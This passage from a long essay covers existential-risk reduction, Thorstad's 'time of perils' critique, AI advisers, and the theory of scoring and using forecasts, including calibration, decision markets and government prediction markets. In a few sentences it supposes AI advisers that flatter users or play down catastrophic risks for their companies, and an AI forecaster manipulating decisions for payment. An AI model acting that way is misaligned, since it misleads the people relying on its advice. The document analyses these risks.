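Here $C_t$ is the output of consumer goods, $H_t$ is the output of safety, and the other terms are constants. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so under certain conditions they should spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the model assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, which would take a lot of wisdom.

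It also matters a great deal how long a fall in risk lasts. If the risk of catastrophe is $r$ every year, the chance of surviving $n$ years is

$$(1-r)^n$$

and the expected number of further years is $(1-r)/r$. Take an annual risk of 0.2%, which comes to about 18% a century, slightly more than Ord's one in six:

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Expected further years |
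|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 82% | 14% | 499 |
| 0.1% for a century, then 0.2% | 90% | 15% | 547 |
| 0.1% throughout | 90% | 37% | 999 |
| 0.2% for a century, then 0.02% | 82% | 68% | 4,183 |
| 0.1% for a century, then 0.02% | 90% | 76% | 4,618 |

Halving the risk for one century helps the people of that century a lot but adds only 48 years to the expected future, while halving it permanently adds 500. If a lasting fall in risk is coming anyway, the temporary halving adds 435 years, because it raises the chance of reaching the safe period.

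A single gain in wisdom probably isn't enough for lasting safety. Suppose risk is proportional to power divided by wisdom, and power grows by 2% a year. Doubling wisdom once would halve the risk, but 35 years later power would have doubled and the risk would be back where it started. Risk would stay down only if wisdom kept growing as fast as power.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued this point most forcefully, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward*. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after Sagan's phrase, is that existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad argues that people who think current risk is very high need this hypothesis to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

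In one of his calculations, the risk is 20% a century, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the danger ends after two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the danger instead lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

Thorstad calls Sagan and Ord's argument that growing wisdom could quickly end the danger "thin on details". In his view, they say little about what becoming wise involves, why anyone should expect wisdom to increase dramatically, or how that would produce a quick and very large drop in risk. He grants that prejudice may recede and that people may think more about the future, but he considers these trends moderate, familiar and very unlikely to be enough.

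Ord also suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues, such as unity and patience, even if its members don't. Thorstad argues that, for countries with at least 5% of the world's people, unity could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important, which is orders of magnitude less than the hypothesis requires. A country with 5% would take 20 times as many people into account as it does now if it cared about everyone, and China and India, each with over 15%, would take fewer than seven times as many into account. Voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are. Thorstad allows that some virtue, or several together, could be enough, but says nobody has made that case in detail.

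The request for details seems fair. The calculation about unity is less convincing because it measures how much more a united world would care, and risk need not fall in proportion. A little more cooperation can nearly remove a hazard when governments are already close to a deal, as it did with CFCs, but much more concern might change nothing when they are far apart.

A weaker version of the argument also survives Thorstad's objection. Wise advice that prevented one war this century would be well worth having, even if risk later rose again. But nobody has yet shown that wisdom would lower risk for good.

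### When the power and the wisdom both come from AI

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. AI could also change how fast wisdom grows. Human institutions learn slowly, but advice from AI systems, if it were good, might improve along with the rest of the technology.

Cotton-Barratt worried that AI might automate clever action before wise action, and saw automating good thinking as a possible target for differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come early. The case for such work depends on wisdom gaining more from it than power does.

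In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber predicts that listening to AI advisers could avert the apocalypse. The main danger in the essay is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates out of control. Goldhaber sets three conditions: people must trust AI advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find the truth, and the advisers must share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. If an explosion really is dangerous, such advisers would warn everyone against it, and humanity could act together on the warning.

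Goldhaber describes two ways this could happen. In one, everyone has an adviser that has largely stopped flattering its user. Most people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion and that everyone else is hearing much the same. Once a large majority know they agree, public pressure stops the race. In the other, governments face a standoff in which each has reason to sabotage its rivals' AI systems before one of them gains a decisive lead. Their advisers make sure everyone understands the situation, and suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement. Such advice might have helped in 1962, although an American adviser would have had to find out about the tactical weapons, or at least ask whether there were any.

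The conclusion is not very surprising if the three conditions hold, but meeting them is difficult, and Goldhaber lists many reasons for doubt. Advisers might entrench what their users already believe, and it might be too hard to check whether their advice is wise. AI companies also have a strong incentive to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks. Perhaps the most serious problem is that building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter systems. In that case, the advisers would arrive too late because power had grown faster than wisdom.

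Another objection is that many disasters come from interests rather than ignorance, and advice only helps with ignorance. Jonas pointed out that the unborn have no lobby, so a government can know what it is doing to them and carry on. Thorstad notes that safety is a global public good, which each country would rather let others provide. A government might accept that an AI race is dangerous and still prefer racing to being overtaken. The objection seems right in many cases, but probably not in the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war and nearly stumbled into one because they misunderstood the situation. Advisers can also sometimes change what is in a government's interest, for example by finding an agreement that each side can verify. They would be of little use against someone who wants the disaster, and Sagan doubted that the threat of retaliation would have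 stopped Hitler from using nuclear weapons.

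## Why can a calibrated forecaster still leave decisions no better?

Jonas distinguished the power to foresee results from the power to evaluate them, and AI has so far made more measurable progress on the first. Better probabilities often improve decisions, but in several well-understood cases people gain little or nothing from relying on a forecaster with an excellent record.

### Scoring a forecaster

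Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain $p_t$ on each of $T$ days, and let $x_t$ be 1 if it rains on day $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster has good calibration if it rains on about 70% of the days when they say 70%, and likewise for every other probability they use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - x_t)^2$$

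Now group the days by forecast. Let $\bar{x}(p)$ be the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster said $p$, and let $\beta$ be the frequency over all days (the base rate). The score splits into three parts:

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t - \bar{x}(p_t))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\bar{x}(p_t) - \beta)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\beta(1-\beta)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

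Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. The last term depends only on the weather.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show why the distinction between calibration and resolution matters with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster knows the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The whole difference comes from resolution. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

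The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the true probability is $q$ and someone says $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is proper too, but it treats small probabilities very differently.

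### Calibrated but uninformative

The value of a forecast depends on what somebody would do with it. Meteorologists often model that decision with two costs, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for forecasts of heavy rain a few hours ahead. Protection costs $C$, and going unprotected when the rain comes costs $L$. A user who trusts the forecast should protect whenever the forecast probability of rain, $p$, exceeds $C/L$, so only the ratio of the two costs matters for the decision.

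Suppose it rains on 10% of days and protection costs 0.2 of the loss. These four forecasters are all perfectly calibrated:

| Forecast | Resolution | Brier score | User's cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% on a fifth of days, 0% on the rest | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100% on 7% of days, about 3.2% on the rest | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on the rest | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |

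The first forecaster never gives a probability above 20%, so the user never protects and loses 0.10 a day, the same as with no forecast. With the second, the user protects on a fifth of days, including every day when protection is needed, and loses 0.04 a day.

The third forecaster has a much better Brier score than the second but is slightly worse for this user. The third identifies most rainy days with certainty, but the remaining rainy days, 3% of all days, are among those given a 3.2% chance of rain, when the user doesn't protect. A user whose protection cost half the loss would do better with the third forecaster, at an average cost of 0.065 a day rather than 0.10.

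Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is calibrated by every bounded proper score. But the Brier score and another proper score can rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters in opposite orders, because the scores weigh resolution differently.

If users' ratios $C/L$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is exactly twice the average of how much more they pay than they would with perfect foresight. Half of its total weight therefore goes to people who should act only when the probability is 50% or more, and very little goes to people who should act at 1%.

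Calibration doesn't even show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that forecasters who may randomise their forecasts can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the process they are forecasting.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could achieve calibration by calculating and announcing each day's chance of rain. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that a single randomised strategy achieves calibration against every possible rainmaker. About $N^3$ days are enough to reduce the calibration error to at most $1/N$, so about 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

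It is also fairly easy to calibrate an expert's forecasts. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecaster gave the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this removes the calibration error and keeps the resolution. Resolution is harder to get because someone has to find patterns in the weather.

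A calibrated forecaster may also work against the user's interests. Suppose that in the example above the forecaster sells the protection and knows exactly when it will rain. They could forecast a 20% chance of rain on half of all days, including every rainy one, and 0% on the rest. It rains on a fifth of the days marked 20%, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Protection is just worth buying at a 20% chance of rain, and a user who buys it on all of those days pays an average of 0.10 a day, the same as with no forecast. The seller sells five times as much protection as the user needed.

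*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies what such a forecaster would do if users also tolerated a small calibration error. In the paper's basic case, the forecaster does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones, and reporting those in the middle accurately. This seems relevant to AI advisers because their suppliers may profit from users' decisions.

### Rare disasters barely affect the score

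The expected cost of an error in the Brier score is $(p-q)^2$, so it depends on the absolute gap between two probabilities. For the logarithmic score it is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which depends heavily on their ratio when the event is rare. The two scores disagree about which of these errors is worse:

| Forecast | True probability | Added to Brier score | Added to log score |
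|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 57% | 53% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |

The Brier score penalizes a four-point error on a question with near-even odds about twenty times more than estimating a 1% risk of disaster at 0.1%. For decisions, the error about the disaster may be far more serious. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $5 billion a year. At a 1% annual risk, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A government that believes the risk is 0.1% expects to lose only $1 billion a year and rejects the safeguard. Confusing 53% with 57% changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between 53% and 57% of the loss.

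Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the score for this sort of reason. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score than one who always says 25%. Jewson considers the first forecast a disaster, because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and recommends scores based on likelihood, such as the logarithmic score. That score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% if the event then happens. Some statisticians think this is too harsh, but *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points to independent reasons not to give zero probability to something possible.

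Jewson's objection is too strong in general, because whether 0% or 25% is the worse forecast depends on the user. A forecast of 0% harms someone who should protect once the risk reaches 5%, while a forecast of 25% harms someone who should protect only once it reaches 20%. But in catastrophes the loss is enormous compared with the cost of protection, so nearly all the relevant users should protect even when the risk is low, and the logarithmic score looks clearly better.

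Changing the score doesn't solve the shortage of data, though. Compare a forecaster who says 0.1% every year with one who says 1%, and suppose that a hundred years pass without a disaster. The evidence favours the first forecaster by

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{100} \approx 2.5$$

to 1, which is weak evidence for a century of waiting. If the true risk were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of a quiet century, and the worse forecaster would then have the better record under either score.

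*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at outcomes, whether the expected amount of data is enough to distinguish the forecasts. Its examples with a true probability of 0.001 use between 2,000 and 20,000 cells. Nobody will observe thousands of comparable situations that could lead to nuclear war, and Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century can be checked against one outcome at most.

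*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened tends to discredit skilful ones when events are hard to predict. For example, someone who predicts a crash every year will have a perfect record in crash years. Forecasts of quantities, such as the height of a flood, have a related problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses proofs that proper scores cannot reliably separate forecasts that differ in how they treat extremes.

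### What the theory guarantees

There is a more encouraging body of theory about forecasters who don't know what their users want. It measures success by regret, which is how much better a user would have done with a simpler forecast. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, compare the forecaster with someone who announces the overall frequency $\beta$ every day. If $u(a,x)$ is the user's payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $x$, then

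$$\text{Regret} = \sum_t u(a_\beta, x_t) - \sum_t u(a_t, x_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the best action if the forecast is right and $a_\beta$ the best action given only the overall frequency.

A good Brier score does not guarantee low regret. In one example, it rains on half of 100 days. The forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.25 for someone who says 50% every day. The user must bet each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against rain wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A user who hears 50% every day always bets on rain and makes 40. A user who trusts the forecaster makes only 30, because they bet against rain on ten days when it rains and lose 0.9 each time.

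The trouble is that the forecaster says 0% on days when the chance is really 20%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration rules out this kind of harm. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then no user's regret exceeds four times the total calibration error,

$$\sum_p |p\,n_p - m_p|$$

where $n_p$ counts the days on which the forecaster said $p$ and $m_p$ the rainy ones among them. So with perfect calibration, nobody would have done better by using the overall frequency. This is a real advantage of calibration over a good average score, and it holds even if the forecaster knows nothing about the user.

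Calibration is more than users need for this guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded proper score, and give a method that keeps it to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a single method whose regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for every bounded proper score and only like $\log T$ for smooth ones such as the Brier score. Over 10,000 forecasts, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\ln T$ is about 9, ignoring constants.

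Both papers still compare the forecaster with the best fixed forecast, which is a very low standard. The forecaster who said 10% every day has zero regret for every user, even though their users lose 0.10 a day and could have lost only 0.04. Frongillo and colleagues' method takes the average of past outcomes and adds a little random noise, so it meets the standard without using any meteorology. The guarantee is that people who trust the forecasts will be no worse off than if they had used the base rate, but they may be no better off either.

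The guarantee also requires bounded payoffs and many rounds. If the stakes of one decision can be a million times those of an ordinary one, the bound on regret is a million times larger. A government that faces a decision only once has no later rounds to average out its losses.

Scoring forecasters this way might also make them less honest. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can still reduce their U-calibration error by exaggerating their uncertainty. They prove that any measure that protects all users and scores sensible forecasts fairly has some version of this problem. Adding a little random variation to the true probabilities mostly removes it.

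Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether these theoretical effects appear in real weather forecasts. They compared the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. They simulated users who relied on one or the other to decide whether to protect crops from frost, whether to protect people from heat, and how much wind power to promise in advance.

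One of their measures was decision calibration, which holds when the cost that users expect from a forecast matches the cost they end up paying:

$$C_{\text{gap}} = |C_{\text{expected}} - C_{\text{observed}}|$$

Which model did better depended on the frost task, even when the tasks differed only in the temperature that kills the crop or in the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. In the heat task, Raeth and Ludwig found differences between the models only when they looked at decisions. In the wind task, which needs accurate forecasts across all wind speeds, the models differed little.

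These users were simulated, and Raeth and Ludwig made up their costs because they could not find a published cost function for any weather decision. So the study shows that rankings can change under plausible costs, but not how often they change for real farmers. Decision calibration isn't enough by itself either. A user who hears 10% every day expects a cost of 0.10 and incurs a cost of 0.10, so the gap is zero. Raeth and Ludwig therefore want both the gap and the observed cost to be small.

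### Forecasts about one's own choices

Weather forecasting is an easy case because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. Government decisions are supposed to change the outcome being forecast, which creates further problems even for a forecaster with good resolution.

As the gene drive example showed, a conditional forecast can be accurate without measuring what the choice causes. Suppose malaria surges in half of all years. In a surge year, 10,000 people die without a licence and 8,000 with one. In a normal year, 4,000 die without a licence and 3,000 with one. A licence therefore saves 1,500 lives a year on average. But suppose governments grant licences in 80% of surge years and only 20% of normal ones. Deaths then average 7,000 in years with a licence and 5,200 in years without, because most licences are granted in surge years. A forecaster who reports these two numbers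 is exactly right, but a minister who chooses the option with the lower number will refuse a licence that would save lives in either kind of year.

In symbols, the forecaster reported $E[\text{deaths} \mid \text{licence}]$, but the minister needs $E[\text{deaths} \mid do(\text{licence})]$, where "do" means that someone grants the licence regardless of the circumstances. A forecaster could estimate the second quantity if asked, but the estimate is hard to check. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that people only observe what follows the option they chose, so they can't easily score forecasts about the options they rejected.

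Forecasters can have a reason to mislead when their forecasts affect which option is chosen and they are rewarded only for forecasts about that option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes markets in which traders bet on the result of each option and the decision-maker then picks whichever looks best. Suppose a ministry will fund the more promising of two vaccines and cancel all bets on the other. A trader knows that vaccine A has an 80% chance of working and B 70%, but the market currently gives A 79% and B 40%. The trader would earn almost nothing by correcting A's price, which is nearly right, and much more by correcting B's, but only if the ministry funds B. So the trader pushes A down to 60% and B up to 70%, the ministry funds the worse vaccine, and the trader loses nothing on A because those bets are cancelled. If traders earn the improvement in Brier score, this trader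 expects to earn 0.09 by lying and 0.0001 by being honest.

The trader in this example doesn't care which vaccine wins. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof that certain types of decision market always allow this kind of manipulation. One remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to adjust the payments for how likely each option was. That restores the incentive to be honest, but it sometimes means knowingly choosing the worse option, which few governments would do with a gene drive. An AI forecaster trained on the same payments as the trader would have the same incentive to manipulate the decision.

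Forecasts can also change what they forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a self-defeating prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be wrong. Suppose central bank staff predict 6% inflation, the bank raises interest rates, and inflation comes in at 2%. The forecast was wrong by four points, but it was very useful because it led the bank to act. If the staff had predicted 2% because they expected the bank to raise rates, and the bank had then seen no need to raise them, the forecast might have been just as wrong and done harm.

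Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) suggest in *Forecasting with Feedback* that something like this affected the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. Between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, when the forecast was one percentage point higher, inflation a year later was about one point higher too. The relationship was negative by the mid-2000s and indistinguishable from zero towards the end of the data, in 2016. Economists have usually treated such patterns as signs of irrational forecasting or of a preference for erring in one direction.

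In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, however, a rational forecaster who is unsure how strongly policymakers will respond should give biased forecasts. A bold forecast provokes a larger and less predictable response, so the forecaster accepts some bias to reduce the variance. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that this is the whole explanation. But it does mean that both good and poor records are ambiguous when policymakers act on the forecasts.

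Finally, probabilities don't determine how much the outcomes are worth. Suppose forecasters agree that a gene drive would save 1,000 lives and has a 5% chance of wiping out a species that people want to keep. A minister who thinks the species is worth more than 20,000 lives should refuse the licence, and one who thinks it is worth less should grant it. If better forecasting lowers the chance to 4%, the threshold rises to 25,000. Ministers whose valuation lies between the two figures should now grant the licence, but a minister who values the species at 1,000 lives and one who values it at a million will still disagree. Even a technical-looking input like $C/L$ in the rain example includes a judgment about how bad the loss would be. The forecasts also cover only outcomes that somebody thought to ask about.

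### When better forecasts do help

Forecasting can still improve decisions. The second forecaster in the rain example reduced the user's costs from 0.10 to 0.04 a day, achieving three-quarters of the saving possible with perfect foresight. A general result also favours resolution. If one calibrated forecaster subdivides another's groups of days, no user does worse on average by acting on the finer forecasts, whatever their costs. But two good forecasters usually divide the days in different ways, and then which one is better depends on the user.

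The claim that calibration and good average scores are not enough to improve decisions is strongest for rare catastrophes and for decisions that affect the outcome. It is weakest for frequent decisions with known costs and quick feedback, such as whether to grit the roads tonight, where a better forecaster should save money almost immediately.

The cost-loss rule also suggests that a minister could get more from a forecaster by first working out roughly how likely a harm would have to be to change the decision. If that threshold is 0.5% and every competent forecaster says between 2% and 10%, more accuracy won't change the decision, and the minister can spend the effort on finding a better option. If the forecasts fall on both sides of 0.5%, resolution at very low probabilities is worth improving, even though the improvement would hardly show in a Brier score.

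## Do accurate forecasts change what institutions decide?

A minister who has worked out a threshold for acting still has to act when the forecast crosses it. In 2026, people who fund and produce forecasts argued about how often decision-makers do so. The argument began with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The critic who wrote it had been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade on whether events will happen.

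### The dispute over $100 million

The critic counts nearly $100 million that philanthropists in the movement have spent on forecasting, and sees no proof that it has improved any important decisions. Malaria charities, by contrast, can point to about 200,000 lives saved. The critic suspects that forecasting keeps its funding largely because it has become part of the movement's culture and because it is a fun game that feels like work.

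The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential. He wrote that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials. His most specific public example is a tournament in which forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. That result partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. But Coefficient Giving also funds forecasting, so its decision is weak evidence that a sceptical ministry would act on forecasts.

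The reply also argues that think tanks are the fair comparison, because their benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. That seems reasonable, but think tanks may be an easy standard to meet. In *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, doubts that think tanks owe their influence to their reports. One think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies, has written the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government.

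The institute depends on the kind of grant that the critic wants to end. The critic is arguing against self-interest, having status to gain if people thought forecasting useful, but some of the post's accounting was inaccurate. The post said that the Swift Centre had received millions in funding. The centre replied that it hadn't and that most of its income came from clients, and the critic accepted the correction.

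The institute has shown its confidential case studies to its funders, but it is hard to tell what funders have concluded. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March 2026 but has continued to make key forecasting grants through other funds. The public evidence shows neither that forecasting has improved important decisions nor that the money was wasted.

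### What officials do with a percentage

The Swift Centre's executive director, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, agrees that forecasts rarely change decisions and largely blames the forecasters. In the director's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions no official has asked. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, have told the director that once a tool more or less works, users would rather have help identifying the right questions than a probability.

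A forecast also has to reach the minister. Officials clear each submission first, and the director expects them to send back any that includes a raw percentage because they'd find it too technical. If the number gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it, since the director worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

The director still thinks numbers are useful, mainly because they reveal disagreement. Two advisers can both say altered mosquitoes are "likely" to cross the border and think they agree, although one means 55% and the other 95%. Once they write the numbers down, they have to explain the gap, and one may know something about the wind that the other doesn't. This helps even if neither is a very accurate forecaster.

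A researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that makes forecasting grants, investigated one such grant to a security think tank. Almost everyone the researcher interviewed saw good forecasts as a side effect of the work needed to produce them, such as writing useful questions and breaking an argument into parts. The researcher knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

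The Swift Centre has tried to act on its diagnosis. In February 2026 it launched a competition, giving entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios and asking them to turn these into four pages of advice for a named political leader, with options and a recommendation. The format suits an official with 15 minutes to read a brief. The centre received 29 entries but has not shown that any of them changed a decision. Its director also sells this kind of help and has complained of struggling for funding while platforms and research received tens of millions, so the centre's account is not neutral, though it fits the best study of a government prediction market.

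### Prediction markets inside governments

The US government's first planned prediction market, on events in the Middle East, never opened. The Pentagon's research agency dropped it in 2003 after senators condemned it as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the second attempt, a prediction market that opened on the intelligence agencies' classified network in 2010 and ran for about ten years. Traders used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market.

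The programme closed because nobody wanted to be responsible for running it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior policymakers, took it over and then handed it back to the agency that had helped to launch it. That agency's role is to fund research, and its leaders decided that running a mature system was not their job. Funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong:

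| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the platform | 8% |
| Not understanding or trusting the method | 8% |

One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third suspected that mid-level officials feared having their mistakes recorded. An analyst who never used the market had assumed its users were bored people without a real job.

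These percentages are rough, because the interviewers asked how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage, not directly why the old ones failed, and they counted an answer under a heading if any one interviewer thought it fit. Everyone they interviewed already knew about the platforms, so the 48% probably understates how common ignorance of the forecasts' accuracy was among officials in general.

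Most interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought one senior champion could fix it, such as an official who demanded to see the crowd's forecast in every report. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat a requirement as a formality.

The market's history also bears on a common estimate of forecasting's value, which assumes that decision-makers use the forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who values one percentage point of extra accuracy on decisions like the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan at tens of billions of dollars. That figure is right if a point of accuracy lowers the chance of a $3 trillion mistake by one point, since 1% of $3 trillion is $30 billion. But if decision-makers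 look at the forecast only one time in fifty, the expected value falls to $600 million, and it falls to zero if the government would have invaded regardless of the forecast.

Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, to forecast matters such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The Economist reported that 1,300 people, including staff from 41 departments, made more than 10,000 forecasts in the programme's first year. By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023), a similar programme supporting the US government, announced that the two programmes would compare answers to the same questions.

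Its most interesting success came from a question about jihadist activity in Mozambique in October 2020, when the pandemic was taking up most of the government's attention. The forecasts suggested that the risk was greater than officials had thought, which led others to look more closely. They later proved right, but much of the benefit came from someone having thought to ask about Mozambique.

The Swift Centre's director says the UK has since closed its internal market. The reason is unclear, as neither the government nor outside researchers appear to have published an evaluation. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions", so some people in government still wanted forecasts then.

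### Hanson on organisations that prefer not to know

In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, described trying to sell firms internal markets to forecast sales and completion dates. The firms usually didn't doubt that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but they still weren't interested.

Hanson's explanation is that forecasts also affect coalitions, blame and motivation inside an organisation. A manager needs a coalition to start a large project, and a late forecast of failure could break up that coalition. If the project does fail, a record of respected colleagues' doubts would make it easier to blame the manager. Staff may also work hardest when they think a deadline is achievable but not certain, so a manager may not want them to learn that their chance of meeting it is 5%.

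More recent testimony supports this. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which wrote the software for Cosmic Bazaar, says that his two companies have worked with more than 150 organisations. He says that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or leaders didn't use the results, never because the predictions were too inaccurate. He has watched organisations ignore very accurate forecasts of late product launches and overspent budgets. He sells forecasting software, so he has a reason to blame his customers. But irrelevant questions are a less plausible explanation here than for the US market's failure, since a firm presumably cares whether its own product will be late.

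At a Harvard conference in June 2026, Philip Tetlock described a similar incentive among experts. In his view, prominent forecasters have little reason to state numbers, since the best they can do is tie and they lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026). Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the same audience that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about. Both could be right, because an organisation may ignore some forecasts as irrelevant and others as unwelcome.

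To make people take accuracy seriously, Hanson wanted governments to legalise betting on disputed claims, and he wanted a culture in which people would be embarrassed to disagree in public but refuse to bet. Such betting is now largely legal. The critic puts trading on prediction markets at about $500 billion a year, but much of it is on sport and short-term price moves. Legalisation has not obviously made institutions care more about accuracy, although Hanson said that track records would also need new social norms.

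### What experiments have found

Controlled studies are better evidence than anecdotes from interested parties. Most of these studies look at how officials respond to research findings, not forecasts, but the two are similar enough for the results to be informative.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that uses psychology to improve things like official letters. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27% of cases. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, reports that they adopted 25% of the changes that seemed to backfire, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of those that clearly worked.

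The results may still have influenced adoption. The adoption rate was 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% for the third with the largest. That is only about four adoptions against nine, so the gap could be due to chance or to a real effect that 73 trials are too few to detect.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter it tested. Cities adopted changes to existing letters more often than completely new letters. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, since DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute it to inertia, because an improved letter goes out again the next year by default, while somebody has to arrange for a new one. Experts and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

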